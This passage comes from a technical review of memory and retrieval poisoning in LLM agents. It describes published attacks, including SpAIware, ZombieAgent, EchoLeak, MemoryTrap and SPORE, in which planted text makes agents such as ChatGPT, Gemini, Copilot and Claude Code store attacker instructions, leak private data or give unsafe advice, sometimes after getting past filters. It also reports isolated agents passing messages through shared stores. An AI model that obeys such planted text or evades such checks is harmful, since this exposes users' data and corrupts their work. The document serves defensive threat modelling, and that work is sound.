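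Lampson suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry when blocking it would be impractical. He estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry only a few bits or tens of bits, which can be an effective limit against someone trying to steal a large file.

Limiting the volume of data helps much less when a language model reads it. In the file-lock example, someone has to write a receiving program that decodes each bit. A language model can interpret an ordinary sentence without any prior arrangement with its writer, and one sentence may be enough to change what the model does. The part of Claude Code's memory index that loads automatically can be up to 25KB, enough for about 250 sentences of 100 characters each. The false note about the security check needs only one. Any limit strict enough to keep out such a sentence would also keep out most of the notes that make the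 memory useful.

A limit on the volume of outgoing data can also fail. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that agents choosing what to send can use even a single bit to reveal the most damaging fact, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis.

Operating systems deal with shared resources partly by giving each process its own memory and making processes exchange results through explicit channels. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate equivalent within the agents it studied. An agent's successive tool calls share a single context, so text returned by one tool is still there when the agent decides how to use the next one.

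### Isolated agents that share a store

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared package cache.

The incident prompted a controlled experiment at Tampere University in Finland. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use each other's work when they shared a store but no prompt mentioned other agents.

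Each trial had four agents and one key-value store, which holds short entries under names called keys. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, meant to save it from repeating work. At each step, an agent could list the keys, read an entry, write an entry or submit its answer. Entries didn't show who had written them.

Two of the four agents each had half of the same calculation. In one trial, one agent received the number 861298 and the other received 659838. Both had to add up the digits of their own number and report the product of the two sums (34 × 39 = 1,326), but neither received the other's number. The remaining two agents had separate problems they could solve alone.

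In that trial, all four agents first listed the store and found it empty. The two partners each saved their own sum under the symbol used in the task. They listed the store again, saw a new key named after the missing value, read it and submitted 1,326. Each agent had found the missing number in what appeared to be its own notes.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A second researcher in the same group then rebuilt the system from a written protocol, using the original prompts but without seeing the original code. The table shows how often any agent read an entry written by another agent, and how often both partners answered correctly.

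| Model | Read another agent's entry: original | Read another agent's entry: rebuilt | Both partners right: original | Both partners right: rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | too few valid trials | 34 of 50 | too few valid trials |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
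| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The rates in the bottom four rows are low because those models' agents usually wrote nothing, so their partners had nothing to find. The low rates don't mean that the models refused to read other agents' entries. Across both versions, when a listing showed an entry from another agent, a read followed in 493 of 501 trials.

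Abrahamsson and colleagues then ran a follow-up in which they changed one thing at a time, using a design they fixed before collecting any data. In one set of trials, they gave each agent a private store and kept the prompts and operations the same. In another, they removed a clause that told agents to check the workspace again before submitting. For GPT-6 Astra, the number of trials out of 50 in the original and rebuilt versions was as follows.

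| Store | Told to check again | Read another agent's entry | Both partners right | At least one partner wrote an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 | 50 and 50 |
| Shared | No | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 28 and 23 |
| Private | Yes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Private | No | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 27 and 20 |

The agents had no joint successes when each had a private store instead of a shared one. They kept writing to their stores, and they used them more than before because they kept checking for a value that never arrived. Since only the sharing had changed, this is strong evidence that the shared store made the joint successes possible.

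The clause about checking again, an ordinary piece of advice about careful work, determined whether information passed between the agents. Every partner looked at the store at the start, while it was still empty, and the other partner typically wrote its first entry one step later. With the clause, 99 of 100 partners in the original version and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one looked again after that entry appeared. Without it, none did.

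The clause had less effect on the other models. In the original version, GPT-5.4 mini read another agent's entry in 33 of 50 trials with the clause and 11 of 50 without it. The rebuilt version showed no clear effect, but many of its trials were excluded because the replies were badly formatted. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely read another agent's entry with or without the clause.

In another test, the researchers placed both partners' results in the store before the agents started, which is close to the case of a store filled before isolation began. All four models tested found and used the results. For each model, both partners were right in at least 48 of 50 trials in the original version and in every valid trial in the rebuilt one. Two of these models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had almost never succeeded with an empty store. A model that rarely writes to a store may still rely on what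 it finds there.

The experiment shows that agents read each other's entries and that this changed their answers, but not that they meant to communicate. GPT-6 Astra's partners wrote about as often when nobody else could see the store as when it was shared, which suggests they were keeping notes for themselves. In the original version, the researchers searched the recorded reasoning of the 381 partners that had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned anyone else, and 20 of those did so before they had seen another agent's entry.

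Counting reads can also exaggerate how much agents cooperate. The second researcher had first run the experiment with independently written prompts, and GPT-5 nano read another agent's entry in 17 of 50 trials. In most of these reads, an agent had returned to its own entry, saved under a common name such as "temp", and found that another agent had overwritten it. GPT-6 Astra also cooperated less with these prompts, and both partners gave the right answer in only 13 of 50 trials.

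The task made sharing easier than it would often be in practice. It named the missing value, so the partners tended to use matching keys, and all four agents in a trial were copies of one model. The results show that a shared store can carry influence between agents that don't know about each other. No agent tried to deceive another, so the results don't measure how often a hostile entry would succeed.

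### Harm without an outbound connection

People and other programs use what an isolated agent produces, so a planted record can do damage even if the agent never contacts the attacker. In the build-script example, the harm occurs when the developer ships code without the security check. An isolated agent can't install an outdated package, but it can add the package to a list that the next connected build will install from.

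*MalTool* classifies planting records in an agent's memory or knowledge base as an integrity violation, because it can lead to incorrect results for the user. The study also includes tools that delete memory files or records the agent needs for later tasks. A malicious tool already on the machine wouldn't need a network connection to do either.

Bad advice may be harder to notice. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examines security agents that consult public write-ups on how to find and exploit software flaws. The study placed misleading write-ups among genuine ones and tested agents on 11 security puzzles and 11 real vulnerabilities. To explain why agents rejected some false claims and adopted others, it distinguishes claims they can check against local files, claims they judge from what the model already knows, and claims that only evidence they cannot see could refute.

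Isolation can make this problem worse. An agent with web access could look up whether a security check really is obsolete, while an isolated agent may have only the false note to go on. In a harmless example from the Tampere experiment, an agent working alone read an entry that said 77, noticed that it was wrong and submitted its own correct answer of 52. That agent had everything it needed to work out the answer, whereas the partners had no way to check the number they were missing.

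Lampson remarked that wrong results from a program leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves none. But that evidence is useful only if someone recognises the result as wrong, and a script that lacks its security check but otherwise runs correctly may go unnoticed.

Planted text can also influence an agent's judgement without giving an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of promotional language added to a research paper, which may change an agent's assessment of the paper without changing what the paper contributed. It proposes the standard that irrelevant additions to untrusted data shouldn't affect the agent's decision. That standard doesn't seem to cover a false notice about a supplier's bank account, because the notice is relevant to the payment.

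An isolated session can also pass a bad record to a connected one. The same paper describes a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a colleague. Text planted in a log file leads the agent to include secret settings in the report. If an isolated session wrote the report and a connected session sent it, the secrets would still leave the machine, even though the first session can't send anything and the second sends only what the user asked it to send. The attacker benefits if they can read the report, for instance because the team posts it on a public bug tracker.

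A stored instruction may have no effect until the agent runs with network access. In Leong's tests, some models acted on a stored email rule only when the user asked them to send something, so tests run only in isolation could miss the danger.

### Private records in tool calls

Stores can leak private data as well as bring in false text. Many services tie each user's memory to an identifier so that no other user can retrieve it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, show that this doesn't protect the memory from the tools the agent calls. An agent often includes remembered details in its request to a tool, and whoever runs the tool receives them. For example, it may disclose a health condition when it books a medical appointment.

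Their attack, SPORE, uses a malicious tool whose replies keep influencing the agent after it has read them. The agent retrieves more of the user's records and includes them in further calls to the tool. With GPT-5-mini and a memory of 200 records, the attack obtained 47.0% of the records when users made 20 requests that called the tool, and 80.0% when they made 200, which the researchers call the unlimited condition.

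The attack can also leave a record in long-term memory that restarts it in later sessions. This version extracted 76.5% of the memory after one request that called the tool and 200 everyday questions on subjects related to the planted record. It extracted 42.0% when the questions had little in common with the record. Adding an instruction not to transmit private data reduced the extraction rate for the first version of the attack from 80.0% to 32.5%.

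Gao and colleagues conclude that services need to isolate memory from individual tools as well as from other users. Network isolation would keep stored records from leaking through a tool if it also cut off that tool. If it covered only the agent's shell commands, the agent could still send the records to the tool over a connection that the user had approved.

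## Cases found in products in use

Most of the attacks described so far ran on systems that researchers had set up for testing. Security researchers have also attacked products in everyday use, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code.

A working demonstration proves that an outsider's text can change how an agent in shipped software later behaves. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because researchers adjust an attack until it works and then publish that version. Nor does it show how much harm anyone has suffered. Several of the companies behind these demonstrations sell protection against such attacks, so their explanations of how an attack works are more reliable than their claims about how dangerous it is.

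### Facts saved about a user

ChatGPT's saved memories enter every new conversation, so one malicious entry can affect every later conversation. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a 2024 blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how an attacker could use this in ChatGPT's Mac app. The attack required the user to ask ChatGPT to read an untrusted document or website. Text there led ChatGPT to save an instruction that made it send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server in later conversations. The app sent this data by automatically loading an invisible image whose web address contained it.

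OpenAI treated the false memory and the leak as separate problems. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that outside text could plant memories, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. In June he sent a demonstration in which the planted memory also leaked data, and in September OpenAI released a version of the Mac app that blocked leaks through image addresses. The web version of ChatGPT had checked these addresses since December 2023, but the Mac app had launched without an effective check.

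For users with the updated app, the fix stopped conversations from leaking through that route, but it did not protect the integrity of ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger points out that a website or document could still get ChatGPT to store false memories. Those memories could then shape the answers a user got.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack that also wrote to ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT saved instructions from a file the user had shared with it. From then on, it carried out the attacker's task before answering any question. In the demonstration, that task was to leak sensitive data. The confidentiality problem had therefore returned too, as it can whenever attackers can still write to memory and find another way to get data out.

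Google's Gemini generally avoids using sensitive tools while it processes untrusted text, and this restriction seems to cover its memory tool. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around it by delaying the memory write until the user's next message. He uploaded a document and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini add to the summary that it would save certain facts if the user gave a common one-word reply. When he gave one, Gemini treated the write as his own request and recorded that he was 102 and thought the earth was flat. He confirmed that the attack had worked by asking Gemini his age.

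The user therefore had to upload the document and then reply. Gemini also shows a notice with a link to the saved facts whenever it uses the memory tool, so an attentive user could notice the new entry. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, but Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant. Google left open whether it would change the product. Rehberger promised to update his post if it did, and he has recorded no change.

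The need for a reply may not hinder the attack much, since Dash and colleagues' most successful attack on OpenClaw also waited for one. But neither their tests nor Rehberger's demonstration gives a success rate for Gemini.

### Memory loaded as system instructions

An agent's software determines how much authority a saved record has when it returns to the context. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, developers can turn on memory. A model then summarises each session when it ends, and the software puts the summary into the system instructions of later sessions, where it has the highest authority. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

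*When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, describes an attack on this kind of memory. The researchers built a travel assistant with a separate memory for each user. An attacker had to persuade the user to give the assistant the URL of a malicious web page. Hidden text on the page imitated the format of the summarising model's instructions, and the model included the attacker's instruction in its summary.

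The assistant's reply in that first session looked normal, because the hidden text was aimed at the summariser and was unrelated to the user's question. In the scenario, the user returned several days later to book a trip. The assistant made the booking, then sent the booking details to the attacker using the same ordinary web-reading tool that had fetched the hostile page.

Unit 42 doesn't consider this a flaw in Bedrock and reports no change to the product. The researchers ran the attack with Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filter, turned off. Amazon replied that the filter's policy against prompt attacks is effective, and Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate this particular attack, but it reports no test with them on. The demonstration therefore applies to agents with memory on and the filter off, and is weak evidence about agents with better protection.

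Claude Code also used to give memory the same rank as system instructions. The version that Cisco researchers tested loaded the first 200 lines of a project's memory file into the system prompt. Their attack is called MemoryTrap in *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an April 2026 Help Net Security interview with Idan Habler, one of the researchers.

Any program running under the user's account could write to the memory files. Cisco used a software package that runs code when installed. The user asked Claude Code to set up a project, approved its offer to install the packages and accepted a dialog about trusting the project. The package's code then overwrote the memory of every project on the machine. It also changed a setting so that the attacker's text would enter the context before every prompt, and set automatic memory to turn back on if the user had disabled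 it.

The researchers then asked the agent where to store an API key, which a program uses to log in to an outside service. The agent recommended a source file that the project keeps in version control, where other people could read the key. It advised against the usual safer places and gave no warning.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. Claude Code still loads the memory index at the start of every session, so a planted line now has less authority but still enters the context. Cisco says the change significantly reduces the problem but publishes no test of the agent after it. Leong's test with a rule marked as unvalidated suggests that lower authority may not always be enough. The change concerns the memory files, and Cisco doesn't mention any change to the setting that added text before every prompt.

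Anthropic and Cisco disagree about where the security boundary lies. Anthropic holds that the user of the machine is fully trusted, that scripts running under the user's account share this trust, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is reasonable because a script that can edit the memory files can usually also read the user's other files and run programs, so it has little need of the agent. But poisoned memory still affects the agent after the script has finished, and removing the package wouldn't restore the old memory files. The agent can then give bad advice in unrelated projects, and the user may trust that advice because it comes from their own assistant.

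In the interview, Habler warns that a poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Cisco's published demonstration reached all of one user's projects but did not test spread between users.

### A mailbox as a retrieval store

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's files, chats and email. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee, so anyone could put text into one of the stores that Copilot searches. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the firm Aim Security used a single email to extract private data.

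The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the victim did have to ask Copilot a question for which its search returned the email. To make a match more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many workplace subjects, expecting the software to split it into chunks, one of which might match the victim's question. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects, but doesn't say how often. The email didn't have to be saved to memory, because any matching question could retrieve it as long as it stayed in the mailbox.

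Once the email was in the context, it led Copilot to put sensitive information from the same context into the address of an image. When the user's browser requested the image, the request sent that information out. The information could include the chat history and any internal files Copilot had fetched for the question.

The attack got past several protections. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed the email because it was written as if to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in some formats. The browser would load images only from an approved list of domains, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request. An approved list that limits an agent's network access has the same weakness, because any listed service that forwards requests can carry data to unlisted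 destinations.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) dates the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft fixed the problem in the hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers. Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

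*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Such scores reflect how easily an attacker could reach a flaw and how serious the result could be, but they don't measure how often an attack succeeds.

The same paper describes Shadowleak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected the feature to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address with that information in it. The agent made this request from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own network and computers might not have seen it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. The paper says that this case, too,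 is not evidence of an actual campaign against users.

### Evidence of use in the wild

Dash and colleagues list the Gemini and Bedrock cases among "real-world incidents", but in both cases the researchers played both attacker and victim. The July 2026 incident with the shared package cache happened outside a demonstration, but the text in the cache came from OpenAI's own agents, not an outside attacker.

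The main evidence that outsiders try to plant memories in real users' assistants comes from Microsoft (2026). In February 2026, its security researchers reported that companies were doing this to promote themselves. The companies' websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. If the assistant saved this, it might favour the company in later answers.

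The company's text arrives in the box where the user types, so the assistant has little to distinguish it from text the user wrote. Microsoft says that Copilot separates user instructions from outside content, but that protection may not help when the outside content arrives as a user instruction.

Over 60 days, the researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that let a website owner add such buttons with almost no technical work.

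These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request or whether any recommendation changed. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions because of a planted recommendation is hypothetical. The count may also be too low, because it would miss a button whose link never appeared in an email. It doesn't measure reach either, since one distinct request could have appeared in a single email or in thousands.

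Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and continues to update them. These include filters for known forms of prompt injection, monitoring for new ones, and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. Microsoft also warns readers that their assistant may already be compromised. That is possible, but the counts don't show how likely it is.

*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a more cautious view from November 2026. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says that attackers aren't yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples come from researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings, which concern ordinary businesses promoting themselves. But it is one expert's judgement, and victims may not notice an attack whose harm comes weeks after the false memory is stored. The absence of known victims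 is therefore weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for ransomware, whose victims find out at once.

Some newer evidence of criminal use involves instruction files, not saved memories. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for an agent to install malware and steal session tokens, which let a thief act as a logged-in user. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and reproduced it with both Codex and Claude Code.

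The company couldn't establish how the file reached the folder, but it suspects that a website made the browser download it. An agent started in that folder would read the file. The company thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because their agents are meant to follow such files. If the account is right, this was an attack on a real user, but the account comes from one company and concerns one machine.

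Criminals have also used other files that belong to coding agents. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026. The malware exploited configuration files associated with Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, which may have let it keep running on a machine. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages, but this doesn't show that any model followed planted text, because a configuration file can start a program without the model reading anything. Still, malware that can change an agent's configuration can often also edit its memory files, as the package in Cisco's demonstration did.

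## Threat models that treat stores as channels

A threat model describes who might attack a system, through which channels, with what powers and to what end. Teams often begin one by drawing the system's network connections and marking where a firewall blocks traffic. The drawing should also show stores as connections, because a store passes text from whoever writes to it to whoever reads it. If stores are left out, an agent without network access looks unreachable from outside, even if outsiders can write to a store it reads.

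### Mapping who can influence an agent

The map is a graph. Each person, program, store and agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if text can pass between them. Drawing and using it takes five steps:

1. List every store the agent can read.
2. For each store, list everyone who can write to it, directly or through another program.
3. Draw an arrow for every write and every read.
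4. Start at the agent's context and follow the arrows backwards to find everyone whose text could reach it.
5. Follow the arrows forwards to find the sensitive actions the agent can take, and those that later sessions and other agents can take after reading what it wrote.

Some stores are easy to leave out when listing the channels in a threat model. Xie and colleagues list workspace files, databases and any state an agent's tools keep between sessions, as well as memory and document indexes. For the same purpose, Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents* divides an agent system into five zones, including one for memory and state and another for communication between agents. The list should also include summaries of old conversations and some settings. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) argues that an agent's trusted components include local configuration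 files and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, and the article's author helps lead its work on memory poisoning.

Caches are perhaps the easiest stores to miss, because developers add them for speed. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* examines a hobby project's chat agent, which answers questions about health data. The agent's software caches tool results by data type and date, but not by session or user, so one session can receive a result that another stored. Velida accepts this because the project has only one user. With many users, the same cache could pass false data, or one person's health records, to someone else.

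The second step has to include indirect writers, such as a stranger whose email some program copies into the index.

For the backward search, let $c$ be the agent's context and build up a set $R$ of points that can influence it:

$$R_0=\{c\},\qquad R_{i+1}=R_i\cup\{u : \text{an arrow runs from } u \text{ to some } v\in R_i\}.$$

The search stops when a round adds nothing new, so it can handle loops, which an agent always creates when it writes to its own memory.

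Text can travel along a path only if each write happens before the next read on that path. A connection that no longer exists still counts if text crossed it earlier and remains in a store. For example, a map of only the current connections would miss anything a setup script downloaded before someone turned the network off.

### A coding agent behind a firewall

Consider an invented company whose coding agent runs in a container without network access. The agent can read three stores, which the company makes available as local folders:

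- Team memory holds notes by the developers and the agent, and loads at the start of each session.
- A document index covers the company's own documents and a support mailbox. An indexing program adds new mail every hour.
- A package mirror holds copies of public software packages. A connected program refreshes it each night.

The coding agent can edit the project's code and add notes to team memory. A release agent, which does have network access, reads the same memory and publishes new versions of the product.

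The first round of the backward search finds the three stores, along with the developer who types the request. The next round finds the other developers, the indexing program, the program that refreshes the mirror, and the coding agent itself, since it writes to team memory. Further rounds reach the mailbox and the authors of the public packages, and finally anyone in the world who knows the support address. The firewall has removed the direct arrow from the internet to the agent, but this path remains:

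$$\text{sender}\to\text{mailbox}\to\text{index}\to\text{coding agent}$$

The forward search starts with the code, which the coding agent can change. It also reaches the release agent, because a note in team memory passes from one agent to the other. A sentence in an email could therefore influence what the company publishes, even though the agent that reads the email can't publish anything.

The company could cut any of these arrows, at a price.

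| Arrow | A way to cut it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sender to mailbox | Accept mail only from known addresses | New customers can't report bugs, and known senders may still forward hostile text |
| Mailbox to index | Leave mail out of the index | The agent can't find bug reports |
| Index to coding agent | Remove the search tool | The agent also loses the company's own documents |
| Package authors to mirror | Have a person approve each new version | Staff time, and security fixes arrive later |
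| Mirror to coding agent | Allow only packages already installed | Work that needs a new package stops |
| Coding agent to team memory | Let only people write notes | The agent's lessons are lost unless someone records them |
| Team memory to coding agent | Start every session with an empty memory | Developers have to repeat their instructions |
| Team memory to release agent | Give the release agent its own notes | Two sets of notes to maintain |
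| Coding agent to code | Have a person approve every change | Slower work, and reviewers miss things |

The company can't keep outsiders away from the coding agent by cutting a single arrow on the incoming side, because the mail route and the package route share no arrow. It could block both routes by leaving mail out of the index and approving packages by hand. But then the agent couldn't find bug reports, and if a developer pasted them into team memory instead, the sender would again have a path to the agent, through a person who might not notice anything odd.

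Cutting a route also stops only new text, so team memory would keep returning any claim the agent had already saved from an email. Closing one route can even lead an agent to use another. When Leong removed the tool that recalled memories, some models recovered the attacker's instruction from the document index instead.

In a large company, the backward search on such a map will reach nearly everybody, so the bare list of names isn't much use. The map is more useful for comparing routes, since it shows which sensitive actions strangers can influence without any employee's approval, and which single arrow most of those routes share. It doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed on any of them, so the company also needs measurements that start from the same kind of attacker.

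### Five kinds of attacker

The experiments on memory and retrieval give their attackers very different powers.

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | Studies that assume it |
|---|---|---|
| Author of outside content | Publish or send text that the agent or an indexing program may read | Pulipaka and colleagues; Zhang, Zhao and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Leong |
| Ordinary user of a shared agent | Send requests and see the replies | Dong and colleagues |
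| Fellow tenant | Use a separate account on the same service, and look for faults in the separation | No example |
| Another agent | Write to a store that the target also reads | Abrahamsson and colleagues, though none of their agents was hostile |
| Operator with write access | Edit the store directly | Chen and colleagues; Gadgil and colleagues |

A tenant is one of several customers whose data a service keeps apart on shared machines. Unlike text from an ordinary user of a shared agent, text from another tenant isn't supposed to reach the target at all. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's summary of OWASP's guidance, lists leaks between tenants' vector stores as one form of memory poisoning.

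An outsider can gain an operator's powers through a malicious software package. Once installed, the package runs under the user's account and can edit memory files, as the one in Cisco's demonstration did.

Xie and colleagues draw the most explicit boundary between privileged and unprivileged attackers. Their attacker may use only the interfaces the system offers in normal operation, and can't edit the stored state or the context, change the software that runs the agent, or force a later session to read anything. By this standard AgentPoison, the attack by Chen and colleagues, needs privileged access. Xie and colleagues' definition still combines two rows of the table, since the attacker may be a user or someone who writes outside content. In their experiments the attacker's material arrived as a request, so their rates apply better to a user than to someone who writes a web page.

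Success rates for different attackers aren't comparable, because the studies start counting at different points in the attack. In the shopping cases of XSPI-Bench, for example, GLM-5.1 kept most attacks out of its store, which held the overall success rate to 34.6%. If the attacker had been an operator who could write the same text directly to the store, the reported rate for the same model would have been 93.3%, assuming the texts GLM-5.1 refused to save would have worked as well as those it saved.

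Reported rates can also measure different stages of an attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) correctly calls MINJA's 98.2% an injection rate, since it counts only stored records. AgentPoison's 63% is for a complete attack, so the two figures don't show that MINJA is the more dangerous of the two.

The definition of success can vary even within one paper. In some experiments, Leong counted an attack as successful if the agent emailed the attacker's address or sent a passage from the sensitive document to any unauthorised recipient. In others, only emails to the attacker's address counted. Leong warns against comparing success rates scored in different ways.

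A team can make such differences visible by describing each path on its map with four labels that Xie and colleagues propose: where the attacker's text comes from, which store holds it, how a later session reads it, and what the attacker wants. The labels for the mail path in the example would be outside content, document index, search, and a change to the code. A published rate is a reasonable first estimate for a path if the study matches it on all four labels and used a similar model and memory system, but few studies will match that well.

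### OWASP, MITRE and NIST

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025, developed with more than 100 specialists. The sixth entry, ASI06, covers memory and context poisoning. Velida quotes the entry's recommendations and checks the health agent against them, so readers can see which arrows each recommendation affects.

The OWASP entry first recommends encryption and narrowly limited access to the stored data. These measures stop someone who breaks into the storage, but they don't protect the mail path, because every program on that path has permission to do what it does. Other recommendations apply to particular data flows: scanning text before it enters memory, keeping users' sessions apart, recording the source of each entry, and preventing an agent's own output from automatically returning to trusted memory. The last of these addresses the loop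 from an agent to its memory and back, which an ordinary list of outside connections would omit.

OWASP's recommendation to "allow only authenticated, curated sources" is easy to misread, because a source can be authenticated without being curated. Velida counts the health agent's sources as authenticated, since its data come from a database and services that require a login. But a login only shows which service supplied a text. The company's mailbox also requires a login, and anyone can still write to it. The protection therefore has to come from curation, which means that somebody decides whose text gets in.

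Velida's treatment of tool results has a similar gap. The software saves the agent's replies and the names of the tools it called, but discards the raw results. Velida concludes that an attacker can't plant text through saved tool results. That is correct for the raw text, but a saved reply may repeat a false claim from a result. Velida later acknowledges that an old reply with bad advice would be in the context whenever the user reopened the conversation. A map would show the missing path, which runs from the tool to the reply, then through the saved history to a later session.

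The US non-profit MITRE keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques that concern agents. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attempts to change an agent's behaviour persistently, either by getting the model to save instructions or preferences or by planting text in a conversation that the model will later reread. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* is closer to the mail path. An attacker places documents where a service the agent uses will ingest them, and may write them to match common queries.

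The ATLAS entry on memory describes a store too narrowly for the worked example. According to PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, the entry treats memory as a database that belongs to one user and is controlled through conversation. Team memory has many writers, and a package can overwrite memory files without interacting with the model. ATLAS can give teams common names for the steps of an attack, which helps them compare incidents, but they can't use it to determine whether one step can lead to the next in their own system.

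NIST, the US standards institute, hosts slides by Sotiropoulos on agent security. The slides present OWASP's lists and its work on agents, so a team shouldn't cite them as a NIST requirement or as independent support for OWASP's advice.

### memorywire and its defaults

General guidance does not cover how a memory system should behave by default. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format that would let agents use different memory systems, with five operations: remember, recall, forget, merge and expire. It also gives an unusually detailed threat model for the format, describing six attackers by their capabilities, goals and prerequisites, along with the existing protection against each and the remaining risk.

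The first attacker gets false facts into memory, for example by misleading the agent. With memorywire, the software can mark a write as needing approval, which hides the new record from every search until a reviewer has compared it with the current memory and accepted it. This would add a review step to the arrow from the coding agent to team memory, but the arrow would remain.

By default, however, a write needs no approval. Unless the company changed the setting or added its own rule, a claim from an email would go from the coding agent into team memory without anyone checking it. Munirathinam acknowledges this and calls the threat of a misled agent "auditable, not preventable". The software logs every write, so an operator can later trace a false record to the call that created it. However, anyone who can edit the database file can also alter the log.

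If every note needed approval, a busy agent might write far more than anyone wants to check. The review software can be set to approve a pattern automatically after a reviewer has accepted it several times. That saves work, but an attacker might be able to exploit it by first sending harmless claims that fit the same pattern. Munirathinam plans to study whether people can review writes quickly and well, and to add a setting that would require approval depending on a record's source, type or content. The company in the example could use that setting to let developers' notes through and hold back anything that began as email.

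Reads never need approval and have no rate limit, so anyone who can make requests under an agent's identifier can extract everything that agent has stored. The extraction would appear in the log afterwards.

The expire operation, which removes old records, is also outside the normal approval process. Munirathinam tested the format with five memory systems. Three of them, mem0, Letta and Cognee, treated an expiry request with no conditions as matching every record, while the two database versions rejected it. A threat model that considers only false additions would not cover this way of emptying the memory.

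Another of the six attackers controls one of several stores that memorywire searches together. The software has to merge their ranked results, and by default it scores each record $d$ by its rank $r_i(d)$ in each store $i$ that returned it, counting from zero:

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_i \frac{1}{60+r_i(d)}.$$

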